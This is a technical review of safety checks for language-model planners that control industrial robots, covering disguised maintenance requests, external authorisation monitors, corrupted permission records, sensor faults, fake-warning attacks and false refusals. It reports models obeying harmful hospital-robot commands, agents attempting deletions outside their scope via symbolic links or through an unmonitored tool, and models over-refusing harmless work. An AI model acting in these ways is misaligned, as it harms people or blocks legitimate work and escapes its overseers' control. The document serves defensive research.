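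Each model could refuse an instruction or return a plan, which a mock server acknowledged as if the robot had carried it out. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. On average, the 72 models broke at least one principle in response to 54.4 per cent of the instructions, and rates for individual models ranged from 6.3 to 98.1 per cent.

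| Group of models | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude models (mean) | 13.5% |
| Gemini models (mean) | 28.0% |
| GPT models (mean) | 36.9% |
| Llama models (mean) | 80.7% |
| All proprietary models (median) | 23.7% |
| All open-weight models (median) | 72.8% |

Newer models were generally safer, and among open-weight models, larger ones were too. The newest models tested date from April 2026, and nearly all the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so today's best planners would probably refuse more often.

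The models were better at refusing commands to steal or to destroy hospital equipment than commands to change a medical device or delay an emergency response. In one example, the user tells the robot to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine. Nakao and Takemoto class this as unauthorised, but a nurse carrying out a doctor's order might use the same words. Some of the failures in this category may therefore reflect missing information about the patient and the speaker, as Taukoor and colleagues found with missing information about machine state.

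To check that the safer models weren't refusing everything, Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each instruction as a harmless one. The models refused 11.9 per cent of these on average. Across all 72 models, refusing harmful instructions was not clearly linked to refusing harmless ones, but the link was strong among the seven Claude models and among the seven Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused 33.5 per cent of the harmless instructions.

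These harmless versions replaced the harmful verb, so a model could tell the two apart by reading them. The paired machine commands instead use the same words but have different correct answers. A good score on the hospital test is evidence that a planner recognises openly harmful requests, but little evidence that it recognises harmful requests worded the same way as legitimate work.

Nakao and Takemoto also added reminders to act responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models. The models' average violation rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. One of them, a small medical model, went from refusing 7 per cent of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3 per cent.

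### No physical test of maintenance wording

None of these studies isolates the effect of maintenance wording on a physical robot, and neither do the robot tests of RoboGuard and SafeGate. Such a trial may still exist.

| Study | What the models did | What their output controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Taukoor and colleagues | Judged or translated commands to industrial machines | Nothing |
| Nakao and Takemoto | Planned a hospital robot's actions | A mock robot server |
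| Leong | Worked as software agents with a deletion tool | Simulated file deletion |
| Hu | Approved or refused software agents' actions | Nothing |
| *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* | Judged a user's identity in conversation | Nothing |
| Pai, two studies | Answered questions about documents | Nothing |

A useful trial could take one command, such as moving an arm at 1,000 mm/s, and change only the stated reason. One version would call the job calibration, another would give an equally long reason unrelated to maintenance, and a third would give no reason. Researchers would test each version with the gate open and closed, and separately with and without a claim of approval. The planner would always receive the true gate position, so missing information could not explain a wrong answer. The closed-gate cases would show whether the planner refuses every command.

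The cell would have to be empty and the arm's speed independently limited. If a maintenance reason raised the rate of dangerous commands from 20 to 30 per cent, researchers would need about 290 trials of each wording to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They could run most of these in simulation. Trials on the physical arm would add late or faulty sensor readings and show whether the controller stopped a command that the planner had wrongly accepted.

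If the stated reason made a large difference, designers would have good grounds to withhold it, as RoboGuard does, from any model that judges safety. They could worry less about maintenance wording in particular if the reason made no difference.

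## What can still pass a check made outside the language model

A checking program outside the language model gives the same answer however a request is worded, but it can still allow a harmful action because the permissions, rules and sensor readings it relies on may be incomplete or wrong. People who favour model judgement can cite these failures as a reason to have the model assess requests too, but those who favour external checks can reply that a site can find and fix most of them more easily than flaws in a model's judgement.

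### A valid token and a harmful job

In October 2026, Leong tested a two-part external monitor on software agents that could delete files. The first part checked each record before it reached the model and admitted only those with a valid authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The second part checked each deletion the model attempted and allowed it only if the software running the agent held a token for the folder involved. The model never received the token.

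The 1,350 trials were divided equally among GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the monitor received | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records | 750 | All rejected before they reached the model |
| A signed record that led to deletion attempts, with no token | 150 | 123 attempts, none allowed |
| The same kind of record, a token for one folder and a target outside it | 108 | 83 attempts outside the folder, none allowed |
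| The same kind of record and token, with a target inside the folder | 42 | Files deleted in 31 trials |
| A deletion that the owner had approved | 150 | Files deleted in 120 trials |
| A request to list or archive files | 150 | No files deleted |

No trial removed a file outside a token's scope. Leong describes the experiment as a test of whether the program works correctly, not an estimate of how well it would resist an attacker who adapts. A correct program rejects an invalid code every time, so the 750 rejections are weak evidence about harder attacks. No other researcher has repeated the experiment.

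In 34 of the 83 attempts outside the folder, the model used a symbolic link, an entry inside the permitted folder that points somewhere else. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. A robot could have the same problem with named routines. If a token permits "joint 2 calibration" and somebody has since added a fast movement to that routine, a check on the name would still allow it. The check has to examine the movements in the routine.

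The main limitation is that the monitor had no rule to distinguish a deletion the owner wanted from one an attacker had induced. Although an attacker controlled the content of the record, the 31 deletions inside the folder passed because a legitimate component had signed the record and the token covered the folder. When Leong allowed the models longer replies, the number of these deletions rose to 36 of 42.

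A technician's login and mission token work like that signature and folder token. They show who is asking and what a supervisor approved, but not what the technician intends. Suppose the token for arm 3 permits movement at up to 250 mm/s while someone is in the cell. A dishonest technician, or a thief with the technician's login, could start an approved movement while a colleague's hand is between the arm and a fixture. The request would match every field of the token, and the arm would stay within the speed limit.

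Narrower permissions limit the damage. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval of a software agent's action to one session, exact parameters, an expiry time and a set number of uses. It also groups some requests by what they affect, so a repeated request needs fresh approval even if its details have changed. At the robot cell, that could stop a technician from using one approval to suspend the same interlock repeatedly.

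A second approver helps less if they read only the technician's explanation, because a false maintenance story can mislead a supervisor as well as a planner. The approval screen should therefore show the exact movement, its limits and the current state of the cell. In the trapped-hand example, an enabling device for each person inside the cell would give better protection, because the colleague could stop the arm without knowing about the token.

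The monitor also checks only the actions that pass through it. In three calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro named a code-execution tool that the monitor did not cover. The sandbox returned a dummy result, so nothing happened, but a real tool might have run without any check.

### False permissions in the record

An authorisation check is only as reliable as its record of who may do what. In their September 2026 study of agent memory, Cerruti and colleagues found two main ways that language models corrupt such a record without any attacker.

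In the first, the model treats a remark as a new permission. One test used procurement histories in which later messages repeated a permission that was no longer valid. The notes permitted 0.5 per cent of unauthorised requests when there were no repetitions and 17.5 per cent when there were two.

In the second, a genuine change never reaches the notes because the model writes a malformed update. The memory software rejects the update, and the old permission remains active.

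An agent's own log entries can also end up recorded as permissions. When Cerruti and colleagues fed log entries back into the notes, the models created 171 permission records that cited only those entries, compared with 4 in a control test. If a robot logs that it suspended an interlock yesterday, its planner could record that entry in its notes as permission to suspend the interlock today.

To test whether the notes caused the unauthorised actions, the researchers took cases in which the notes wrongly permitted a request. They ran each request twice with the same acting model, first with the faulty notes and then with an exact record of the permissions. The model carried out the unauthorised action in 386 of 390 trials (99.0 per cent) with the faulty notes and in 1 of 390 with the exact record. Using a different acting model made little difference.

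A fixed program would have made mistakes similar to those of the acting language models if it had read the same notes. The researchers used such a program to measure false permissions by comparing each request with the stored permissions. When models updated structured notes one step at a time, the notes permitted 10.5 per cent of unauthorised requests in cybersecurity, 25.9 per cent in procurement and 45.4 per cent in finance. These were artificial office tasks, so the rates may not apply to a robot's notes.

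The remedy is to have the check read signed records that the model can't edit, as in *AuthGuard-R*. Cleaning up the notes is less reliable. In one small procurement test, rebuilding the notes from the original messages kept unauthorised actions to 2.5 per cent when the rebuild came last, but the rate was 48.1 per cent when two ordinary updates followed. Keeping only permissions that cited an authorised approver still left 5.4 per cent of unauthorised requests with false permission, because some records cited the right person but misstated what that person had allowed or didn't show that the permission had been withdrawn.

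### A hazard with no rule

Suppose the arm is holding a 15 kg part 1.5 metres above the floor, the gate is open and a technician is underneath. Somebody with a valid token asks the planner to test the gripper. The arm isn't moving, so the guard-gate rule holds, and the token covers a gripper test. Both checks pass, so the gripper opens and the part falls. It lands with about 220 joules of energy, more than 20 times the energy of the 20 kg arm moving at 1,000 mm/s.

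A command can pass a check that should block it if engineers know the safety rule but rely on the sender to include it. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system in which each command lists the conditions it relies on, such as "the line is running". When the sending program left that condition out, the system released a command to restart a conveyor after every pause. When the operator made the condition compulsory for all restart commands, the system blocked them all. A site should therefore attach its rules to the type of action, so that a sender can't leave them out.

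To guard against hazards nobody has thought of, the site can refuse any combination of action and machine state that engineers have not assessed. For example, it might permit the gripper test only when the gripper is empty. SafeGate similarly defers hazards that have no template, but this works only if the language model has listed the hazard.

The reachability filters that Huang and colleagues describe need fewer individual rules, but they still account only for what engineers model. If the model includes the arm's joints but not the part in the gripper, the filter would not predict the part falling.

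### False or outdated sensor values

If the gate switch reports "closed" while the gate is open, the state check will allow 1,000 mm/s. An authorisation check that requires a closed gate will also treat the gate as closed if it uses the same reading, so adding it doesn't protect against this fault.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* lists several ways an attacker could cause this kind of error, including replacing a camera feed, altering sensor data on the wireless link and falsifying a status message so that a failed manoeuvre appears to have succeeded. Authenticating the messages would stop changes made on the network, but hardware inserted between a camera and the robot's computer could still alter the images before any software can check them. A jammed switch would also send authentic messages with the wrong value.

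A second sensor of a different type is a better defence, provided the checker treats the gate as open whenever the sensors disagree. If each sensor missed one opening in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would miss the same opening about once in a million. A shared cable or a single program that reports both values could make them fail together, so the sensors need separate paths to the safety controller.

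Outdated readings are easier to deal with, because each reading can carry a timestamp and the checker can reject old ones. The age limit has to allow for differences between clocks. If a reading may be at most 500 milliseconds old and the clocks may differ by up to 50 milliseconds, the checker should reject any reading whose measured age is over 450 milliseconds.

While testing the file monitor, Leong found that it accepted a record dated 600 seconds in the future, because the record's calculated age was negative and therefore below the age limit. The repaired version rejects records dated more than 5 seconds ahead.

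If a reading is missing, the system that D'Agati and colleagues built blocks commands that start or move something but allows a supervisory stop.

### When the gate opens after approval

A state check can also be correct when the program makes it and wrong by the time the arm moves:

1. At 0 milliseconds, the checker reads the gate as closed and approves a movement at 1,000 mm/s.
2. At 40 milliseconds, a technician opens the gate.
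3. At 100 milliseconds, the command reaches the arm's controller and the movement starts.

Even when the sender is honest and the token is valid, an action that was acceptable when proposed may no longer be acceptable when it is released. D'Agati and colleagues call this kind of failure an "execution gap". A faster checker shortens the time between the check and the movement but cannot remove the risk, because the checker works from a copy of the gate's state. In the researchers' tests on emulated and physical industrial cells, such checks missed operators' pauses that came from a few to more than 100 milliseconds after a command was submitted.

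They also give a formula for the risk. If the gate opens at random at an average rate λ, and Δ is the time between the last check and the start of the movement, the probability that the gate opens in between is

P = 1 − e^(−λΔ)

Suppose the gate opens six times an hour during servicing. If 100 milliseconds pass between the check and the command's execution, the gate will open in that gap for about one command in 6,000. If the command waits 30 seconds after the check for somebody to confirm it, the figure rises to about one in 20. The check should therefore follow the confirmation. These figures assume that the gate's openings are unrelated to the timing of commands, so they are a poor guide to the risk from a dishonest sender who can see the gate and choose when to send a command.

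To remove this unprotected interval, the controller that reads the gate switch has to make the last check itself, in the same cycle in which it starts the movement. In the tests, a cycle took 10 milliseconds. The controller can either check that the gate is closed or check that it has not changed since approval:

| Last check before the movement | Gate opens and stays open | Gate opens and closes again |
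|---|---|---|
| A separate program reads a copy of the gate's state | Arm moves | Arm moves |
| The controller tests whether the gate is closed | Arm stays still | Arm moves |
| The controller tests whether the gate has changed since approval | Arm stays still | Arm stays still |

The last column matters because a technician may have walked in after the check and shut the gate behind them. To detect this, the controller keeps a counter that rises whenever the gate opens or closes, and each approved command includes the counter's value at the time of approval. If that value was 17, opening and closing the gate raises the counter to 19, so the controller rejects the command. The counter must not return to an old value after a restart, or an old approval could match it again. A conventional restart interlock gives similar protection by keeping the arm stopped until somebody resets it from outside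 the cell.

The 2025 paper *Mind the Gap* applies a related remedy to software agents. It replaces separate steps for checking and acting with one combined tool, so the model can't pause between them. For a robot, this helps only if the combined tool runs in the controller that owns the gate signal.

The gate may also open after the arm has started moving. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a correct alarm can still come too late, after the robot has passed the last point from which its backup plan is known to work. This is another reason to lock the gate during fast movements.

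The evidence for making the last check in the controller comes from a prototype with software controllers. D'Agati and colleagues assumed that senders could be faulty but not malicious, and did not authenticate them. They made no claim of physical safety. Leong did not test changes made between check and use. So neither study shows how a complete system would handle a dishonest operator who exploits the gap between the two.

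### An approved job becomes the wrong permission

A supervisor may approve a safe job, but software may then translate the supervisor's words into permissions that are too broad. For example, "Calibrate joint 2" could become permission to move every joint.

Tests of whether a permission is well formed rarely detect that it grants too much access. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a sentence that lets a user read a patient's medical identifier and a corresponding rule that grants access to the whole record. The rule has the right format and contradicts no other rule. When researchers put errors of this kind into correct policies, five structural tests caught only 9.2 per cent of them.

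One remedy is to translate each rule back into English. A separate language model call compares the translation with the original sentence, and a person reviews any rule flagged by the model or by a set of simple tests. Across 714 sentences, the check sent 10.5 per cent to a person and caught 26 of the 31 that contained errors. At a robot cell, a supervisor who reads "may move any joint of arm 3" has a good chance of noticing that "any joint" is wrong. The check missed the other five sentences, and even one such error could injure somebody.

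Conditions can also disappear after a correct translation. The policy language that Habib and colleagues used can't enforce conditions, so their software normally stores them as comments. Permission to run at 1,000 mm/s "while the gate is closed" would become permission to run at that speed at any time, with the condition kept only as a comment. The researchers also tested a stricter version that leaves out every conditional permission, so the system denies those actions. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) identifies incomplete conditions and missing prohibitions as security-critical errors in policies written by language models.

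Translation is also another point at which the wording of a disguised request can mislead a model. If the planner drafts its own permissions, a false maintenance story may lead it to include permission to suspend an interlock. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this a circularity, since the model helps to write the policy meant to control it. One remedy is to have a person approve a readable version of the draft, as in *AuthGuard-R*, though this takes the person's attention.

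The system could also use templates that engineers approve in advance. A safety engineer would write the calibration template once, with its speed limit and gate condition, and the supervisor would fill in only the arm and the time. The model could choose a template but not change its limits. An unusual repair would have to wait until engineers approved a new template.

### What the two checks cover together

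A state check and an authorisation check cover some of each other's weaknesses. If a token wrongly permits 1,000 mm/s with the gate open, the guard-gate rule still blocks the movement. If no rule covers a gripper test, the arm will still refuse one that nobody approved. The remaining failures are those that affect both checks or that fall within an approved job and break no rule:

| Possible failure | Do the two checks together prevent it? |
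|---|---|
| A forged, altered or replayed approval | Yes, if the keys stay secret and every command goes through the checks |
| A false permission in the model's notes | Yes, if the authorisation check ignores the notes and reads current signed records |
| A valid token used for a movement that breaks a physical rule | Yes, if the sensor readings are correct |
| A valid token used for harm that breaks no rule | No |
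| A hazard with no rule, during an approved job | No |
| A false sensor reading that both checks use | No |
| The gate opening between approval and movement | Only if the controller makes the last check |
| A job translated into permissions that are too broad | Only where the resulting action breaks a physical rule |

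## What strict checks cost genuine maintenance

A check that blocks disguised requests will usually block some legitimate and safe ones too. These false refusals mostly cause delays, but they can also be dangerous, for example if the planner won't open a gripper that has closed on a technician's hand. People disagree about how many false refusals, and how much delay, the extra protection is worth.

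### Why most alarms are false

In an invented example, a site receives 1,000 maintenance requests in a year, 2 of them malicious. A filter catches both and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 998, or about 50. The site gets 52 alarms, and 50 of them (96 per cent) are false, although the filter classified 95 per cent of all requests correctly.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

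where p is the share of requests that are malicious, r is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of legitimate requests that it flags. When p is tiny, even a small f dominates the result. For half the alarms to be real in this example, the filter could flag only 2 of the 998 legitimate requests, or 0.2 per cent. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were malicious, the original filter would raise 100 real alarms and 45 false ones.

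Real filters can get close to that rate, but they miss more attacks as a result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage filter for a software agent that writes and runs code. The first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. A second stage rechecked the flagged actions and cut that rate to 0.4 per cent, but it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. At the invented site, adding the second stage would reduce false alarms from about 85 to 4. If misses were independent, the chance of catching both attacks would fall from 87 to 69 per cent.

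The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 dangerous actions, none of them on a robot. A filter for maintenance requests would probably do worse, since one filter that Taukoor and colleagues tested flagged more than half of the harmless machine commands.

The harm from a false refusal also depends on what happens next. Anthropic's filter returns a reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software escalates to a person, so the agent can't keep trying variations until one passes. A robot controller could similarly explain that speed is limited to 250 mm/s while the gate is open. An honest technician could then run the calibration slowly, whereas a refusal without a reason might delay the repair for the rest of the shift.

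### False warnings that stop the robot

If a planner stops whenever it receives a safety warning, anyone who can send it a warning can stop production. The sender doesn't have to get around the robot's rules, because they require the robot to stop.

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested this with four models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each controlled a simulated household robot. The model received a picture of the scene, the current task and a transcript of speech near the robot, then chose one of 25 actions. In the attack trials, the transcript included a short, plausible safety warning.

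The study compared ordinary instructions, which treated the transcript as trustworthy, with six defensive versions. The figures are averages across the four models for the five most effective warnings. "Any disruption" also counts needless alerts to people and replies that acknowledge the warning without continuing the task.

| Instruction to the model | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
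| Trust the transcript | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Continue cautiously and alert someone | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Ignore the transcript | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings | 9.1% | 40.9% |

The defences prevented many stops, but the robot often stalled in other ways. Much of this came from Qwen, which was disrupted in at least 86 per cent of trials under every instruction. Qwen also stalled fairly often when there was no false warning, so the attack did not cause all of that disruption. The paper's figures for stalls without a false warning are inconsistent.

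The greater loss was in safety, as all four models responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine hazard warnings when told to ignore the transcript. True and false warnings can use the same words, and Steinberg and Gal report that every defence that reduced false stops also weakened the response to real hazards.

Removing Qwen's safety training did not help either. The modified model stopped in 14.5 per cent of trials across all the warnings and instructions, compared with 13.8 per cent for the original, and was far more erratic when there was no attack. Separating the channels, so that the operator typed instructions and only background speech went into the transcript, worked better. False warnings then stopped the robots in 2.2 to 3.9 per cent of trials, depending on the model, compared with 4.9 to 14 per cent when the operator's speech also went into the transcript.

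The study tested only defences written into the prompt and used no physical robot. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying voices before the text reaches the model and using hardware interlocks, but tested neither. In a robot cell with a wired emergency stop, people can stop the arm regardless of how the planner interprets their shouts. The planner could then respond to an unverified warning by pausing to ask, and a false warning would delay production without making a real one less effective.

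### Defences and harmless tasks

Defences don't always make a robot refuse more work. Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, paired a harmful task with a harmless one for each of 590 images. In one pair, the harmful task is to smash a water bottle against a counter and the harmless one is to put it in a drawer. They tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 with no defence, with a safety prompt from Google DeepMind's research and with RoboGuard, using four kinds of attack on the harmful tasks. Combining their six sets of images gives these totals:

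| Defence | Harmless tasks accepted | Attacks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 59.4% |
| Safety prompt | 98.0% | 66.1% |
| RoboGuard | 100% | 65.1% |

Acceptance of harmless tasks fell in only one case. With the safety prompt, it went from 93.3 to 90 per cent, a difference of three tasks, on the 90 images that Yeke and colleagues made to cover all their categories of harm evenly.

Oddly, the model accepted more tasks with a safeguard added. In a separate baseline test, the same model accepted 97.6 per cent of harmless tasks with no defence, so variation between runs may explain some of the apparent gain. RoboGuard's perfect score may also be partly due to a fault. Yeke and colleagues found that it sometimes dropped words such as "violently" when it converted an instruction into a plan, which would make a request look milder.

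The models only had to answer "okay" or "deny", so accepting a task doesn't mean that the robot could complete it. *HazardArena* (2026) includes a test on a physical robot arm controlled by a model that turns images and words directly into movement. Training the model to refuse cut the completion rate for hazardous tasks from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent, while success on safe tasks barely changed, from 46 to 47.4 per cent. *HazardArena* cautions that a low completion rate for hazardous tasks doesn't prove that the robot refused them, since it may have tried and failed.

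These results, and SafeGate's acceptance of 77 of 83 safe commands, are good evidence that protection need not block many safe requests when they differ from harmful ones in wording or in the scene. They are weaker evidence about maintenance, since none of the 18 categories of harm in RoboJailBench covers suspending a safeguard.

### When workers defeat the safeguard themselves

Technicians who can't get a job done with a safeguard in place may defeat it by hand. The best recent figures come from *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024 by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV). It reports a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them occupational safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of the machines in their companies, 17.2 per cent temporarily and 10 per cent permanently.

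The respondents also named the tasks for which this happened most often, and could choose more than one:

| Task | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Troubleshooting and clearing faults | 63.3% |
| Set-up and adjustment | 52.1% |
| Repair | 51.1% |

In these jobs, people often need to watch the machine move. DGUV notes that if the machine has no safe operating mode for this, they have an incentive to defeat the safeguard. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) gives the same explanation. Of the respondents, 45.4 per cent said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked gates, compared with 14.9 per cent for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

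Just over half of the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew that a safeguard had been defeated, and only 16.9 per cent could rule this out. Where managers tolerated defeating safeguards, 36.8 per cent of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9 per cent elsewhere. More than a fifth had also seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat safeguards during commissioning or servicing.

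These figures are estimates from people recruited at trade fairs and seminars, through journals and on social media, not results from inspecting a random sample of machines. An earlier German study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), surveyed about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines. According to DGUV, those experts estimated that protective devices were bypassed on 37 per cent or more of machines, and gave simpler or faster work as one reason. Bypassing may have declined since then, as 57.3 per cent of the later respondents believed, but the two samples differ too much to show a trend. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) cites an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from defeated safeguards.

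The surveys don't cover language-model controllers, so they can't show how often a refusal would lead a technician to defeat a safeguard. But a controller will receive requests to suspend an interlock during the same tasks the surveys identify. If a technician responds to a false refusal by making the gate switch permanently report "closed", the state check can no longer enforce the lower speed limit for an open gate. An overly strict filter could therefore make the cell less safe.

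### Approving without reading

A site can avoid many outright refusals by sending doubtful requests to a supervisor. This works only if the supervisor reads them, and people who approve requests all day often don't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises older research that found few people pay attention to permission screens when installing software.

The largest recent experiment concerns coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a controlled test, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early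 in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic was promoting that filter when it published the results, and the testers had no real project to lose. A supervisor whose colleague is inside the cell would presumably be more careful. But if the supervisor at the invented site did no better than the testers, both malicious requests would get through about three times in four.

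People may read plans more carefully than single commands. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, though some may have wanted a better plan. This gives a site some reason to have someone approve or reject a whole job and its limits in one decision before work starts.

Setting permission rules in advance helps only if people use them to allow or forbid actions, not to postpone the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an office assistant through 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. People who were asked to approve or reject every action allowed 40.3 per cent of the out-of-scope ones. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8 per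 cent of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group also blocked fewer of the out-of-scope actions.

Asking a reviewer about fewer actions may make each answer more reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When the system sent this reviewer every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when it sent only 64 per cent of actions. These figures depend on the assumed rate of tiring, and Turan did not test real reviewers. An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer, so a site should treat a sudden rise in routine requests as a warning sign.

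Approval prompts are often poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by software agents. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a controller shouldn't infer from it that a supervisor wants such requests approved automatically.

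### Three ways to handle a maintenance request

When a strict check would block a job a technician requests, the site can leave the decision to a person, offer a narrow service mode, or require the technician to work without the language interface.

Deferring to a person suits unusual repairs, because a supervisor can visit the cell and ask questions that no engineer wrote down in advance. But it delays the work and takes up the supervisor's attention, and there may be nobody qualified to ask on night shifts. If each decision took 10 minutes, the supervisor would need just under 9 hours a year for the 52 flagged requests at the invented site, or about 167 hours for all 1,000 requests.

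Engineers set the limits of a service mode in advance. For the guarded arm, the mode might allow 20 minutes of movement at up to 250 mm/s while the technician holds an enabling device. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* recommends special control modes with enabling devices to discourage bypassing. The site has to pay engineers to design and test the mode, and the technician has to work more slowly. A 30-metre test path takes two minutes at 250 mm/s but 30 seconds at 1,000 mm/s. If the time runs out before the job is done, the arm must stop safely and the technician must restart the mode.

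Without the language interface, the technician uses a selector, a teach pendant and, where necessary, a formal bypass procedure. A disguised message can't authorise the work because the planner isn't involved. The site has to maintain conventional controls and train people to use them, and it loses the convenience of spoken or written commands, which was its reason for buying the robot. The planner could still explain a fault code or find a page in the manual, provided it can't send commands.

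| Response | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to a person | Waiting, and the supervisor's attention | The supervisor approves without reading |
| Narrow service mode | Engineering work and slower movement | Someone causes harm within the limits, or the job doesn't fit the mode |
| No language interface | Training, conventional controls and lost convenience | Workers defeat a safeguard that gets in the way |

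A site can combine the three. Clearing jams and routine calibration are frequent and predictable enough to justify a service mode, and they are among the jobs for which workers most often defeat safeguards. Supervisors would then review only the few jobs that don't fit the mode, and could give each one more attention. The language interface should not be able to suspend the interlock itself, since mistakenly suspending it removes protection from every later movement.
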